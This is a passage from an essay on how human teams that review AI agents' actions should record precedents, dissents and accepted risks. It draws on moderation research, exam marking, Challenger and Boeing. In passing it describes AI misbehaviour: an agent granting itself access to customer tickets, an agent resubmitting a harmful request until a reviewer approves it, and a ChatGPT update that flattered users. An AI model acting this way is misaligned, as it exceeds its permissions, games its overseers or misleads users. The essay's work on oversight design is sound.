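A month later, another agent asks to delete 40,000 files from the contract archive, also unopened for 90 days. It uses the same command and gives the same explanation, so a text search puts the first case at the top of the results. But the nightly backup doesn't cover the archive, so the reason for approving the first request doesn't apply. And while test files unopened for 90 days are probably junk, a signed contract may sit unread for years until there is a dispute. The reviewer should therefore escalate the request.

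To distinguish the two cases, the reviewer has to identify the facts the recorded reason depends on and check each one in the new case. This would have been impossible if the entry had said only "approved". Reviewers often leave out their reasons, though. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities and found an interpretable reason for only about 16% of 3.7 million comments.

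A text search can also miss the right precedent. An agent's request to email 5,000 customers raises much the same issue as a request to delete contracts, because nobody can undo either action, but the two requests share hardly any words. The team should therefore index cases by features such as whether the action is reversible.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to find these features. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system and discussed them in six workshops with 20 legal experts, who identified the facts that would change their view of a suitable answer. For a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, these facts included whether any players were children and what kind of data the company collected. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each question, each changing one such fact, for members of the public to judge.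 A safety team could similarly vary the deletion case, by removing the backup or adding customer data, to see where its reviewers stop approving. Feng and colleagues give examples of the process but don't measure whether it makes decisions more consistent.

Now suppose that in June an engineer tests the backup and can restore only half the files. Ruth had identified the right test in her dissent months earlier, and the team should now overrule the first entry. It should mark the entry as overruled, with the date, the reason and a link to the new ruling, but keep it readable so that people can still understand earlier decisions. It should also find every approval that relied on the entry and check whether any files need rescuing, which is possible only if reviewers record which precedents they used.

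### Do precedents improve decisions?

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared deciding by precedents with deciding by written rules. In the precedent version, people saw a new case beside 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and software derived the decision from those. In the rules version, people read the rules and decided for themselves.

The 35 participants from Reddit judged whether to keep or remove comments in three communities. Another 60 people, all of whom had seen toxic content online, rated the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. They belonged to two groups, only one of which had been the target of such content. Chen and Zhang scored each participant against the existing decisions of that person's community or group.

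When precedents were binding, they raised accuracy over rules by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a Reddit community called AmItheAsshole, the gain was 3.3 points and could easily have been chance. When the same people read the past cases but made their own final decisions, only AmItheAsshole showed a clear gain, and the other four groups had no statistically significant improvement over rules.

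The human results are fragile. Each of the five comparisons could produce a false positive by chance, and Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this, would leave at most one of the four gains significant. Chen and Zhang also tested language models, which gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four groups, and all four of those gains remain significant after the correction.

The experiment measured how well people reproduced their community's past decisions, which Chen and Zhang treat as reliable. It didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed with each other. Reproducing past decisions is a sensible aim for a forum that wants to apply its own norms, but a safety team could score well on the same test by repeating its old false approvals.

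Newer work mostly concerns automated moderation. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives models the five most similar past decisions and reports that the benefit varies widely between datasets. It was largest on a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy. A new review team with few decided cases should expect less from its file of past decisions than an established one.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. For each new post, the system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases. Each one counts as a vote for its own label if the match is close enough. The required closeness varies by case, so a subtly hostile post counts as a precedent only for near matches. If no case is close enough, the new post goes to a person. When the policy changes, staff relabel the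 stored cases instead of retraining the model.

Lu and colleagues report precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% on posts about hostility between men and women, the best figures from several risk categories. A safety team could copy the separate limit on how widely each precedent applies and the referral of cases that match none. Copying the vote would be riskier because it does not use the reason the library stores for each decision, so such a system could easily treat the two deletions alike.

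Cases can also help a team improve its rules. *Botender* (2025) describes an earlier tool, PolicyCraft, that lets community members vote on hypothetical actions, discuss them and then revise the policy. *Botender* itself generates such cases automatically to find where people disagree about how a chatbot should behave. A review team that keeps adding entries about the same sentence in its policy probably needs to rewrite that sentence.

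### How the Oversight Board uses its earlier decisions

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review selected moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Under the Board's charter (2023), earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. A panel can therefore depart from precedent, and the Board archives its decisions publicly so that outsiders can notice when one does.

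The Board also limits which decisions count as precedent. It looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide later ones. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists standard, summary and expedited decisions, all binding on Meta. Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta has already reversed its original decision, and the Board states in them that they have no value as precedent. A review team could similarly keep routine corrections out of its precedent file.

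Oversight Board panels try to reach consensus. If they can't, they decide by majority and may publish the minority's reasons. In a 2025 case about posts on gender identity, the Board found that the posts violated neither Meta's new hate-speech rules nor its old ones. According to the NZ Herald, a minority argued that the posts would have violated the old rules. A later reader can use that dissent only if the record gives the policy version, as Pinterest's labels do.

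A ruling on one post doesn't automatically apply to its copies. When Meta finds identical content in a parallel context, the charter requires it only to analyse whether applying the ruling there is technically and operationally feasible. A safety team has fewer cases, so it can do better by checking each new ruling against open requests.

Critics doubt that the Board decides cases consistently. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, argues that the Board applies its human rights framework unevenly. In an article for the Cato Institute, a former Meta employee who supported the Board's work makes a similar complaint about its defence of free expression. Both criticisms rest on readings of published opinions rather than measurements, and a board that chooses hard cases will tend to look less consistent than one that takes cases at random. *The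 Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* makes the more basic objection that the decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. A review team's precedents would be just as weak if a product manager could ignore them before a launch.

### Exam markers and drift

Exam boards rely less on precedent and more on repeated checks of examiners. In England, senior examiners first agree on marks for a set of students' scripts. Other examiners practise on some of these scripts, then must mark a further set close enough to the agreed marks to qualify. During live marking, the software mixes in more scripts with agreed marks. If an examiner strays too far from those marks, the board can stop them from marking and have someone else re-mark their work.

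The controls don't produce uniform grades. In 2018, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used these known-answer scripts to estimate how often a student would get the grade that the senior examiners' marks implied. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Both subjects had trained markers and live checks, so the kind of judgment each requires must explain much of the gap. A safety team should expect its reviewers to agree more often on whether an agent exceeded its permissions than on whether an answer was manipulative.

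Markers can drift, becoming stricter or more lenient over time, so a single qualifying test is not enough. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 markers who scored writing by 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, studied a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England and found no significant drift across the markers as a group, but individual markers' severity was unstable. The group's average can stay level while some markers become stricter and others more lenient, which matters because only one marker scores each student's work.

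Drift also takes time to detect. Suppose an examiner becomes one mark stricter, and their marks on individual scripts vary around their usual severity with a standard deviation of two marks. The average over n scripts with known marks has a standard error of 2/√n, so a one-mark change reaches two standard errors after about 16 of these scripts. If one script in 20 has a known mark, the examiner will have marked about 320 scripts by then. Safety reviewers are even harder to monitor, because a yes or no contains less information than a mark out of 30, and unacceptable cases are rare.

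### When disagreement is an error

Since 2016, Ofqual has told exam boards to change a mark on review only if the original marking contained an error. If a reviewer would have given an essay 14 but 13 was a defensible mark, the mark stays at 13. This principle works better for probability estimates than for approvals. A team can accept estimates of 2% and 3% as equally reasonable, but if the limit is 5% and two people estimate 4% and 6%, somebody still has to decide whether to approve.

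When raters disagree, carelessness is the first explanation to rule out. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains safety ratings of people's conversations with AI chatbots. In one part, 104 people each rated 350 conversations. Its creators dropped another 19 raters as unreliable. One sign they checked was how many conversations a person rated in less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. Speed is only a clue to carelessness, but it is a safer reason to exclude someone than disagreement, because excluding people who disagree would remove minority views along with careless ratings.

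The dataset has so many raters that it can distinguish a conversation that 40% of people consider unsafe from one that 2% do, which a small team can't do. If 40% of qualified people would object to a case, three reviewers chosen at random will all approve it 22% of the time, and the record will show a unanimous decision.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in strictness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a family of statistical models named after the mathematician Georg Rasch to separate the severity of the rater from the quality of the output. In its simplest form, with P as the probability that a rater calls a case unsafe,

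ln(P / (1 − P)) = r − s

where r is how risky the case appears and s is how lenient the rater is. Suppose r is −1. A strict rater with an s of −1 will object half of the time, and a lenient one with an s of 2 about 5% of the time. If the strict rater objects and the lenient one doesn't, their usual habits explain the disagreement. If only the lenient rater objects, they may have seen something unusual, and the team should discuss that case first.

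Adding the same number to every r and every s leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show whether the whole team is too lenient.

A rater can also be consistent without distinguishing much between cases. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the strictest of the three psychiatrists gave 332 of 360 AI responses the same score for boundaries. Those scores reflect a principle, but they reveal little about which of the 332 responses was worst. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes testing whether a higher score from a given rater goes with a higher chance that the violation is severe.

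Raters may also fail to separate how severe a harm would be from how likely it is. In Jafari and colleagues' data, ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.914. If safety reviewers do the same, a stated "10%" may partly reflect how bad the harm would be, and applying the team's threshold to it would count severity twice.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss texts they had classified differently. Discussion improved accuracy, but whether workers could settle a case depended on why they had disagreed, how strongly they had disagreed at the start, and how good the discussion was. A review team can use the reasons and probabilities its members wrote down beforehand to predict which disputes are worth a meeting.

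| Source of the disagreement | Sign in the written record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer missed a fact | Only one of them mentions it | Show them the fact and let them judge again |
| Different thresholds | Similar probabilities, different decisions | Apply the team's threshold |
| An ambiguous rule | They cite different rules or readings | Get a ruling and rewrite the rule |
| Real uncertainty | Estimates still differ after they share the facts | Keep both estimates and escalate |

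Comparing cited rules seems to be a useful check. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that two AI models cited similar parts of Bluesky's moderation policy when they reached the same decision, and quite different parts when they disagreed.

In practice, the higher-ranking person's decision often stands. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by human moderators on Reddit and found that the person who reversed a decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the person who made it. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. Seniority alone could equally explain it, because they treat the last decision as correct, and 51 days is a small difference between people who may have moderated for years.

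They also say moderators disagreed on one case in seven, but that figure is 13.5% of logged actions. A disputed comment has at least two actions, so disputed comments make up at most about 8% of comments. However, most comments probably never got a second look, and nobody knows how many of those decisions a colleague would have reversed.

### One standard and the minority's view

A team that approves actions needs one standard, partly for fairness and partly because applicants can exploit differences between reviewers. Suppose each reviewer would approve a certain harmful request 20% of the time, independently of the others. If an agent can resubmit the request to a new reviewer after each refusal, it has a 49% chance of approval within three attempts. Recording refusals as precedents would prevent this if reviewers search the file before approving.

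Reviewers can apply the same standard without holding the same opinions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a hope behind case-based approaches to AI that people can agree on particular cases even when they can't agree on broader principles. Ruth and Tomasz might both escalate the contract deletion, Ruth because the agent chose the files itself and Tomasz because nobody could restore them. The team can act on their agreement at once, but it should keep both reasons, since only one of them may apply to the next case.

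The 1,000-output example shows why a minority objection can matter even when the majority is usually right. Suppose three reviewers have B's error rates and make unrelated errors. If two approve an output and one objects, the chance that it is unacceptable is only about 2%, because the two approvals largely offset the objection. If B and C approve and D objects, the chance is about 10%, because C always decides as B does and adds no information. With a threshold of 5%, the team should approve in the first case and stop in the second, though the vote is two to one in both.

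A team that records only majority decisions can't make this distinction or find out later whose objections tended to be right. The sensible compromise is to follow one decision in live work and keep the dissent in the entry, as the Oversight Board does.

### Moderators scored against an auditor

Content moderation is a cautionary example of scoring individual reviewers against a reference answer. In 2019, Casey Newton of The Verge interviewed people who moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Cognizant in the United States. An auditor rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and at the Phoenix site the target was 95% accuracy.

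One former moderator told Newton that accuracy meant only agreement with the auditor. If they both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct. Like a bonus for agreement, this scoring penalises a moderator for reporting a harm that auditors usually overlook. A former auditor said that moderators had also put pressure on him, confronting him in the car park to get their scores changed.

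These accounts come from a few workers and can't show how often the scoring changed a decision. But the arithmetic supports the complaint that people lived in fear of bad luck. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who agrees with the auditor 95% of the time over the long run will fall below the target in 46% of weeks.

Review teams for AI systems could easily reproduce this problem, because an adjudicated answer is also the judgment of a senior colleague. Letting reviewers challenge an answer helps, as long as someone other than the original adjudicator hears the challenge and a successful challenge leads to corrections to both the score and the precedent file.

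### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's common reporting templates apply to data from July 2025, with the first reports in that format due in early 2026. A platform can meet the accuracy requirement without reporting how often its human moderators are wrong, because the requirement covers automated tools.

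As in the audit of the proof grader, the error rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a tool removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, and leaves 4,000 harmful posts online. The platform can truthfully report that 5% of its removals were errors, even though the tool missed 4,000 of the 4,950 harmful posts, or 81%.

Appeals are somewhat more informative here than at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints internally and, as Chu explains, provides for certified outside bodies to settle disputes. People who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, so appeals reveal some false approvals. Harmful posts that nobody reported still don't appear in the figures. An AI developer that publishes an error rate for its reviewers should give the miss rate and the false rejection rate separately, and state how it looked for misses.

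### When the precedent is too lax

The main objection to precedent is that one lax approval can justify many more. The clearest evidence comes from AI models. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases, then changed only the decisions recorded for those cases.

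In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game after three hours of play, over the two-hour limit, because an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund all six times when it was shown three past refusals, and approved it all six times when the researchers changed those refusals to approvals. Across 65 borderline requests, this change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7 points.

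The effect was much smaller (9 points) when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, and its uncertainty interval reached zero. Recorded decisions therefore had the most influence when they came from near copies of the new case, which is when a reviewer would most want to rely on them.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues hid the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved 26.2 percentage points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved refusal. The request may have looked weaker next to strong ones. Even correctly decided precedents lowered DeepSeek's approval rate, from 55.1% without precedents to 44.1% beside correctly approved cases and 28.7% beside correctly refused ones.

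No people made decisions in this experiment, so the size of the effect on human reviewers is unknown. A team could measure it during a calibration review by showing half the reviewers a precedent with its decision and the other half the same precedent without it.

One safeguard is to check old entries before anyone relies on them. Yao and colleagues had a model re-decide each stored case from its facts and show the new answer in place of the recorded one. They then corrupted a quarter of the records to see how far decisions would move toward the false records.

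| What the deciding model saw | Shift with random false records | Shift with false records in the most-retrieved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| Facts only | 2.9 points | 16.7 points |
| Rechecked decisions | −2.0 to 9.8 points across both | −2.0 to 9.8 points across both |

Rechecking removed most of the damage by this measure, but the researchers added this analysis later. On the measure they chose in advance, which also counts the checking model's own mistakes, rechecking reduced the shift by 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal.

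The equivalent for human reviewers is to decide each entry again on its review date without seeing the original decision. A file of 200 entries reviewed every six months would need 400 of these decisions a year, or about 133 hours of work if two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every entry. A team that doesn't have time for this should start with the approvals that colleagues cite most, since those do the most damage if they are wrong.

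The team also has to avoid recording one mistake as several precedents. If one lax approval leads to nine more and all ten become entries in the file, later reviewers see what looks like settled practice, although only the first decision involved any independent thought. Only adjudicated cases should become precedents, and a decision that merely followed one should link to it without counting as another.

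Gradual extension is harder to spot. Suppose the team approves a request with a 3% chance of harm, then keeps approving requests that are each one percentage point riskier than the last. Every step looks small, but after six steps the team is approving a 9% risk when the policy's limit is 5%. NASA's managers came to accept warning signs in a similar way. Reviewers should compare each case with the written limit and the original entry as well as the most recent precedent.

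Blind re-decision fails if everyone on the team has adopted the lax standard. In the deletion example, only an engineer's attempt to restore the files proved that the entry was wrong.

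## Accepted risks that went unrecorded, and systems that record them

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage in these joints after many earlier flights, and each time managers had approved the next flight.

Most of those approvals had a signature and a written justification. But the documents left out some of the signers' assumptions, and senior managers didn't see some of the assumptions that were recorded.

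### How damaged seals became normal

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) explains that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

| Date | What engineers found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Fly, with no mention of the damage at the next top-level review |
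| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once pressure bent the joint | Reclassify the joint as having no reliable backup, then waive the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | Fly, because erosion should not exceed 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, gas had passed primary rings and heated a backup | "Accept risk" |
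| June 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had eroded too | Impose a launch constraint, then waive it for every flight |

The 1984 decision left a margin of about 5%, but the damage found in June 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. The damaged O-ring was in a nozzle joint, while the joint that later leaked on Challenger was between booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, that if the analysis had failed for one type of joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test had hidden the fault in the nozzle joint.

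Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights before Challenger's, and all six landed safely. Each safe flight seemed to support the next approval. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, six successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39% per flight.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. The managers discussing the advice looked only at earlier flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Nobody could inspect one of the 20, because its boosters sank. If damage had occurred at random on seven of the 23 inspected flights, the chance that it would include all four of the coldest was about 0.4%. A safety team makes the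 same mistake if it studies only approvals that went wrong.

### What the papers left out

The 1983 waiver of the backup rule was signed, but neither it nor the official list of critical parts stated the assumption behind it, so later readers couldn't check whether that assumption was true. Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager, testified that he had expected both seals to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly.

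Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem. But according to the Rogers Commission, the two most senior managers in the launch review, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, didn't know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. The stack of readiness papers for Challenger, several inches thick, didn't mention the O-rings.

In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although his team was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." The director of engineering at the responsible NASA centre wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy said he rejected the request, but that staff marked the problem closed by mistake, so it never came up as an open constraint at Challenger's review. The dates only partly support him, because the review took place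 on 15 January and staff entered the closure on 23 January. At the time of the review, the system showed only that Thiokol had asked for the problem to be closed.

Managers at a lower level did not pass on the warning about cold weather. After NASA objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, the NASA manager who could have taken the dispute to Aldrich, testified that he decided not to. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion.

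### The dispute over normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for years and concluded that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan (2004) describes how she first mistook the waivers for rule violations, then learned that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review. After a flight, engineers identified damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and a safe flight then made it a precedent. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Some of the engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

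Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive. But he objects that she too often infers that there was no misconduct from the fact that people followed procedure, which is part of what she has to prove. He also notes that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the paperwork suggests.

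Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, blamed the decision on commercial pressure. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a blog post about his memoir, reports that Thiokol could have lost over a billion dollars of NASA business. It sides with McDonald because the engineers had held specific, documented concerns for at least a year. NASA's *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the centre that managed the boosters, disputes a different charge, that managers communicated poorly. It argues that they had studied the joints, sincerely thought them safe and told their superiors so. The chapter relies heavily on those managers' testimony.

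One of Vaughan's corrections is weaker than she suggests. She accuses the Rogers Commission of misreporting a 1977 memo, which said that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, not that the design itself was. The commission quotes the memo correctly in its history of the joint, though the same chapter opens by saying that NASA's engineers judged the design unacceptable. The official report on the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a similar pattern of accepted damage, but it isn't independent support, because Vaughan says in *NASA Revisited* that she wrote one of the report's chapters.

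The two explanations call for different remedies. If Vaughan is right, managers asked to record the risk would have honestly written that it was small, and probably only someone outside the group, comparing the damage with the original design, would have objected. If McDonald is right, the people who saw the danger needed a way to report it without going through their own bosses. An AI review team can't know which problem it will have, so it should provide for both.

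### Boeing's reviewers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve designs and aircraft on its behalf. Like most AI safety reviewers, these employees work for the company whose products they check, but they also have legal authority.

In 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed one of these reviewers to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery. The reviewer had already determined that the aircraft didn't meet the applicable standards, according to McGraw Hill's *FAA Seeks $3.1 Million in Fines from Boeing* (2025). The FAA had already sent Boeing letters in 2019 and 2020 about possible undue pressure on its reviewers, Claims Journal (2020) reports. Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations* quotes a 2021 inspector general's report, which found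 that the arrangement did not ensure reviewers were "adequately independent".

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised reviewers, 39% of respondents said they had felt pressure, and about 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey did not measure how many unsafe approvals resulted, and reviewers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee investigated how the aircraft had won approval. They found, as quoted by AirInsight, that Boeing's reviewers several times failed to give the FAA important safety information, and that sometimes a reviewer had raised concerns only inside the company. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

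The first crash also shows how an incomplete record can mislead the next person. On the aircraft's previous flight, a faulty sensor had made the software push the nose down, and the crew regained control by switching off power to the system that moved the tail. The House Transportation Committee found that the captain logged the warning messages but not the use of those switches. The next day's crew therefore didn't know what had worked, and they lost control of the aircraft. A note such as "permissions warning, resolved" in an AI team's log would be just as unhelpful, because it leaves out how someone resolved the warning.

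### A more senior signature for a larger risk

The US Defense Department's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is meant to prevent people from accepting large risks on their own. Staff on a programme first plan the safety work and list the hazards. For each hazard, they rate how severe and how likely an accident would be, choose measures to reduce the risk, apply them and verify that they work. Someone with enough authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. Staff track the hazard for the rest of the system's life, and if the risk turns out to be higher than they thought, they must get it accepted again.

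For an accident that could kill someone, the standard's suggested probabilities and the department's rules on signatures work out as follows.

| Chance over the life of one item | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000 | High | The military service's acquisition executive |
| 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The programme executive officer |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | The programme manager |

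For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree in writing. Of the problems at Boeing and NASA, this rule would have helped most with senior managers not knowing about the waivers, because they would have had to sign.

The boundaries between risk levels give people a reason to understate risks. Changing a chance of 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100 barely alters the risk, but it lets someone one level lower sign. Splitting a hazard has the same effect. A fault with a 1 in 500 chance of killing someone is a high risk, but if staff list it as four faults with a 1 in 2,000 chance each, each one is rated only serious. An AI team that adopts this system should have someone other than the requester rate the risk, and should add up related risks before deciding who signs.

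Few AI teams could defend an estimate that the probability of harm is 1 in a million. The standard largely avoids such estimates for software by classifying software by how much control it has and whether anyone would have time to intervene. A team could similarly require a senior signature for any agent that can act irreversibly without a person's confirmation, whatever the estimated probability.

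There seems to be no controlled comparison of programmes with and without this system, so the evidence comes mainly from failures of similar ones. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up, NASA had waivers for over 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and the accident board found that more than a third of the waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show that the operator had identified and controlled its hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe.

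### Putting a dissent on record

NASA now has a formal procedure for handling disagreement over decisions. Staff can agree, disagree but support the decision, or file a formal dissent if the matter is important enough for higher management to review. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and reasons, and what each recommends. The dispute then goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The dissent and the decision stay in the project's records.

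Reinartz could not have ended the Challenger dispute on his own under this procedure if one of the engineers had insisted on a dissent. But the engineers worked for a contractor, Thiokol, and their managers had already overruled them, so they might not have filed one.

A launch decision in 2006 came close to this ideal. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declared the shuttle Discovery not ready, because foam could break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had put their reasons on record but hadn't appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

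That outcome doesn't prove Griffin right, for the same reason that the six flights before Challenger proved little. The case does show that two senior people could object openly and that the person who accepted the risk knew what they objected to. How often junior staff use the procedure, and how often it changes a decision, would be better evidence than one well-known case. A low number of dissents could mean that people agree or that they are afraid to object.

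### Two decisions at OpenAI

Few published reports on AI incidents include what human reviewers saw before the harm. OpenAI's May 2025 account of a failed ChatGPT update is an exception. Some expert testers had said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated evaluations and a trial with users looked good, so the company released the update in April. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company said releasing it had been the wrong decision.

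The testers had noticed a problem, but nobody had defined it as a specific risk. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery and that it had no release test for flattery. As at Thiokol, people with a well-founded doubt had less convincing data than those who wanted to go ahead. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative.

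The other case was a decision about a user rather than an AI output. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. After the shooting, the company said automated tools and human investigators had identified the account for violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI later loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

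The company acted and had a stated threshold, so this was not clearly a silent risk acceptance. That depends on whether someone recorded the remaining risk, the objections and who made the decision, which public reports don't settle. The shooting doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. Judging the threshold would require knowing how many similar accounts staff had reviewed without any violence following.

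### The approvals nobody investigates

All of these cases came to light because something went wrong, so they don't show how often similar approvals ended well. Vaughan also found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the engineering charts for other parts of the shuttle. Over 700 parts were in the same danger category as the boosters, and most of those accepted risks never led to disaster.

Case reports of disasters can't show how much more dangerous an unrecorded risk is than a recorded one, because they leave out the approvals that turned out to be harmless. If nine out of ten disasters followed an unrecorded acceptance, and nine out of ten harmless approvals were also unrecorded, these figures would give no evidence that unrecorded risks are more dangerous. A review team can only make the comparison if it records accepted risks before it knows how they turn out.

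### An approval form

In the invented case of the coding agent that gave itself access to customer support tickets, the senior reviewer ruled that the data's owner should decide. Suppose the owner, Leila, lets the agent keep its access for a few days and fills in this form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The agent can read scanned identity documents and might copy them into its logs. Estimated chance of serious harm: 10%. |
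| Reason | The release needs these tests, and artificial sample data won't be ready until Friday. |
| Owner | Leila, head of support data |
| Expiry date | Friday at 17:00, when the access ends automatically |
| Escalation | Above the 5% limit, so the head of security must also sign. Ruth objects, and her reasons are attached. |

The reviewer has to state the doubt as something that could happen, because the next reviewer couldn't check "some privacy risk". The reason should include any assumption the decision depends on, such as Lunney's belief that the backup ring would usually work. If someone finds ticket text in the agent's logs on Wednesday, the approval should end that day.

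The owner must be one person with the authority to withdraw the access. If the form named a team, each member could assume that a colleague was watching. The expiry date matters most when people are busy, because the access ends if they forget about the form. Anyone who wants an extension should fill in a new form. Ruth's objection goes to the head of security automatically, so neither Leila nor the engineer can decide, as Reinartz did, not to pass it on.

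If reviewers had to complete the form for every case, they would soon start pasting in the same sentence. If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and has a real doubt about ten of those they approve, forms for those ten would take half an hour at three minutes each. Forms for all 200 would take ten hours.

A team can check for this by removing the case details from 20 completed forms and asking a colleague to match each doubt to its case. If the colleague can't, the entries are too vague to be useful. The team should also count how many acceptances it renews. If it renews nearly all of them, the expiry dates no longer limit how long risks stay accepted, and someone senior should decide whether to fix the underlying problems or openly accept them as permanent.
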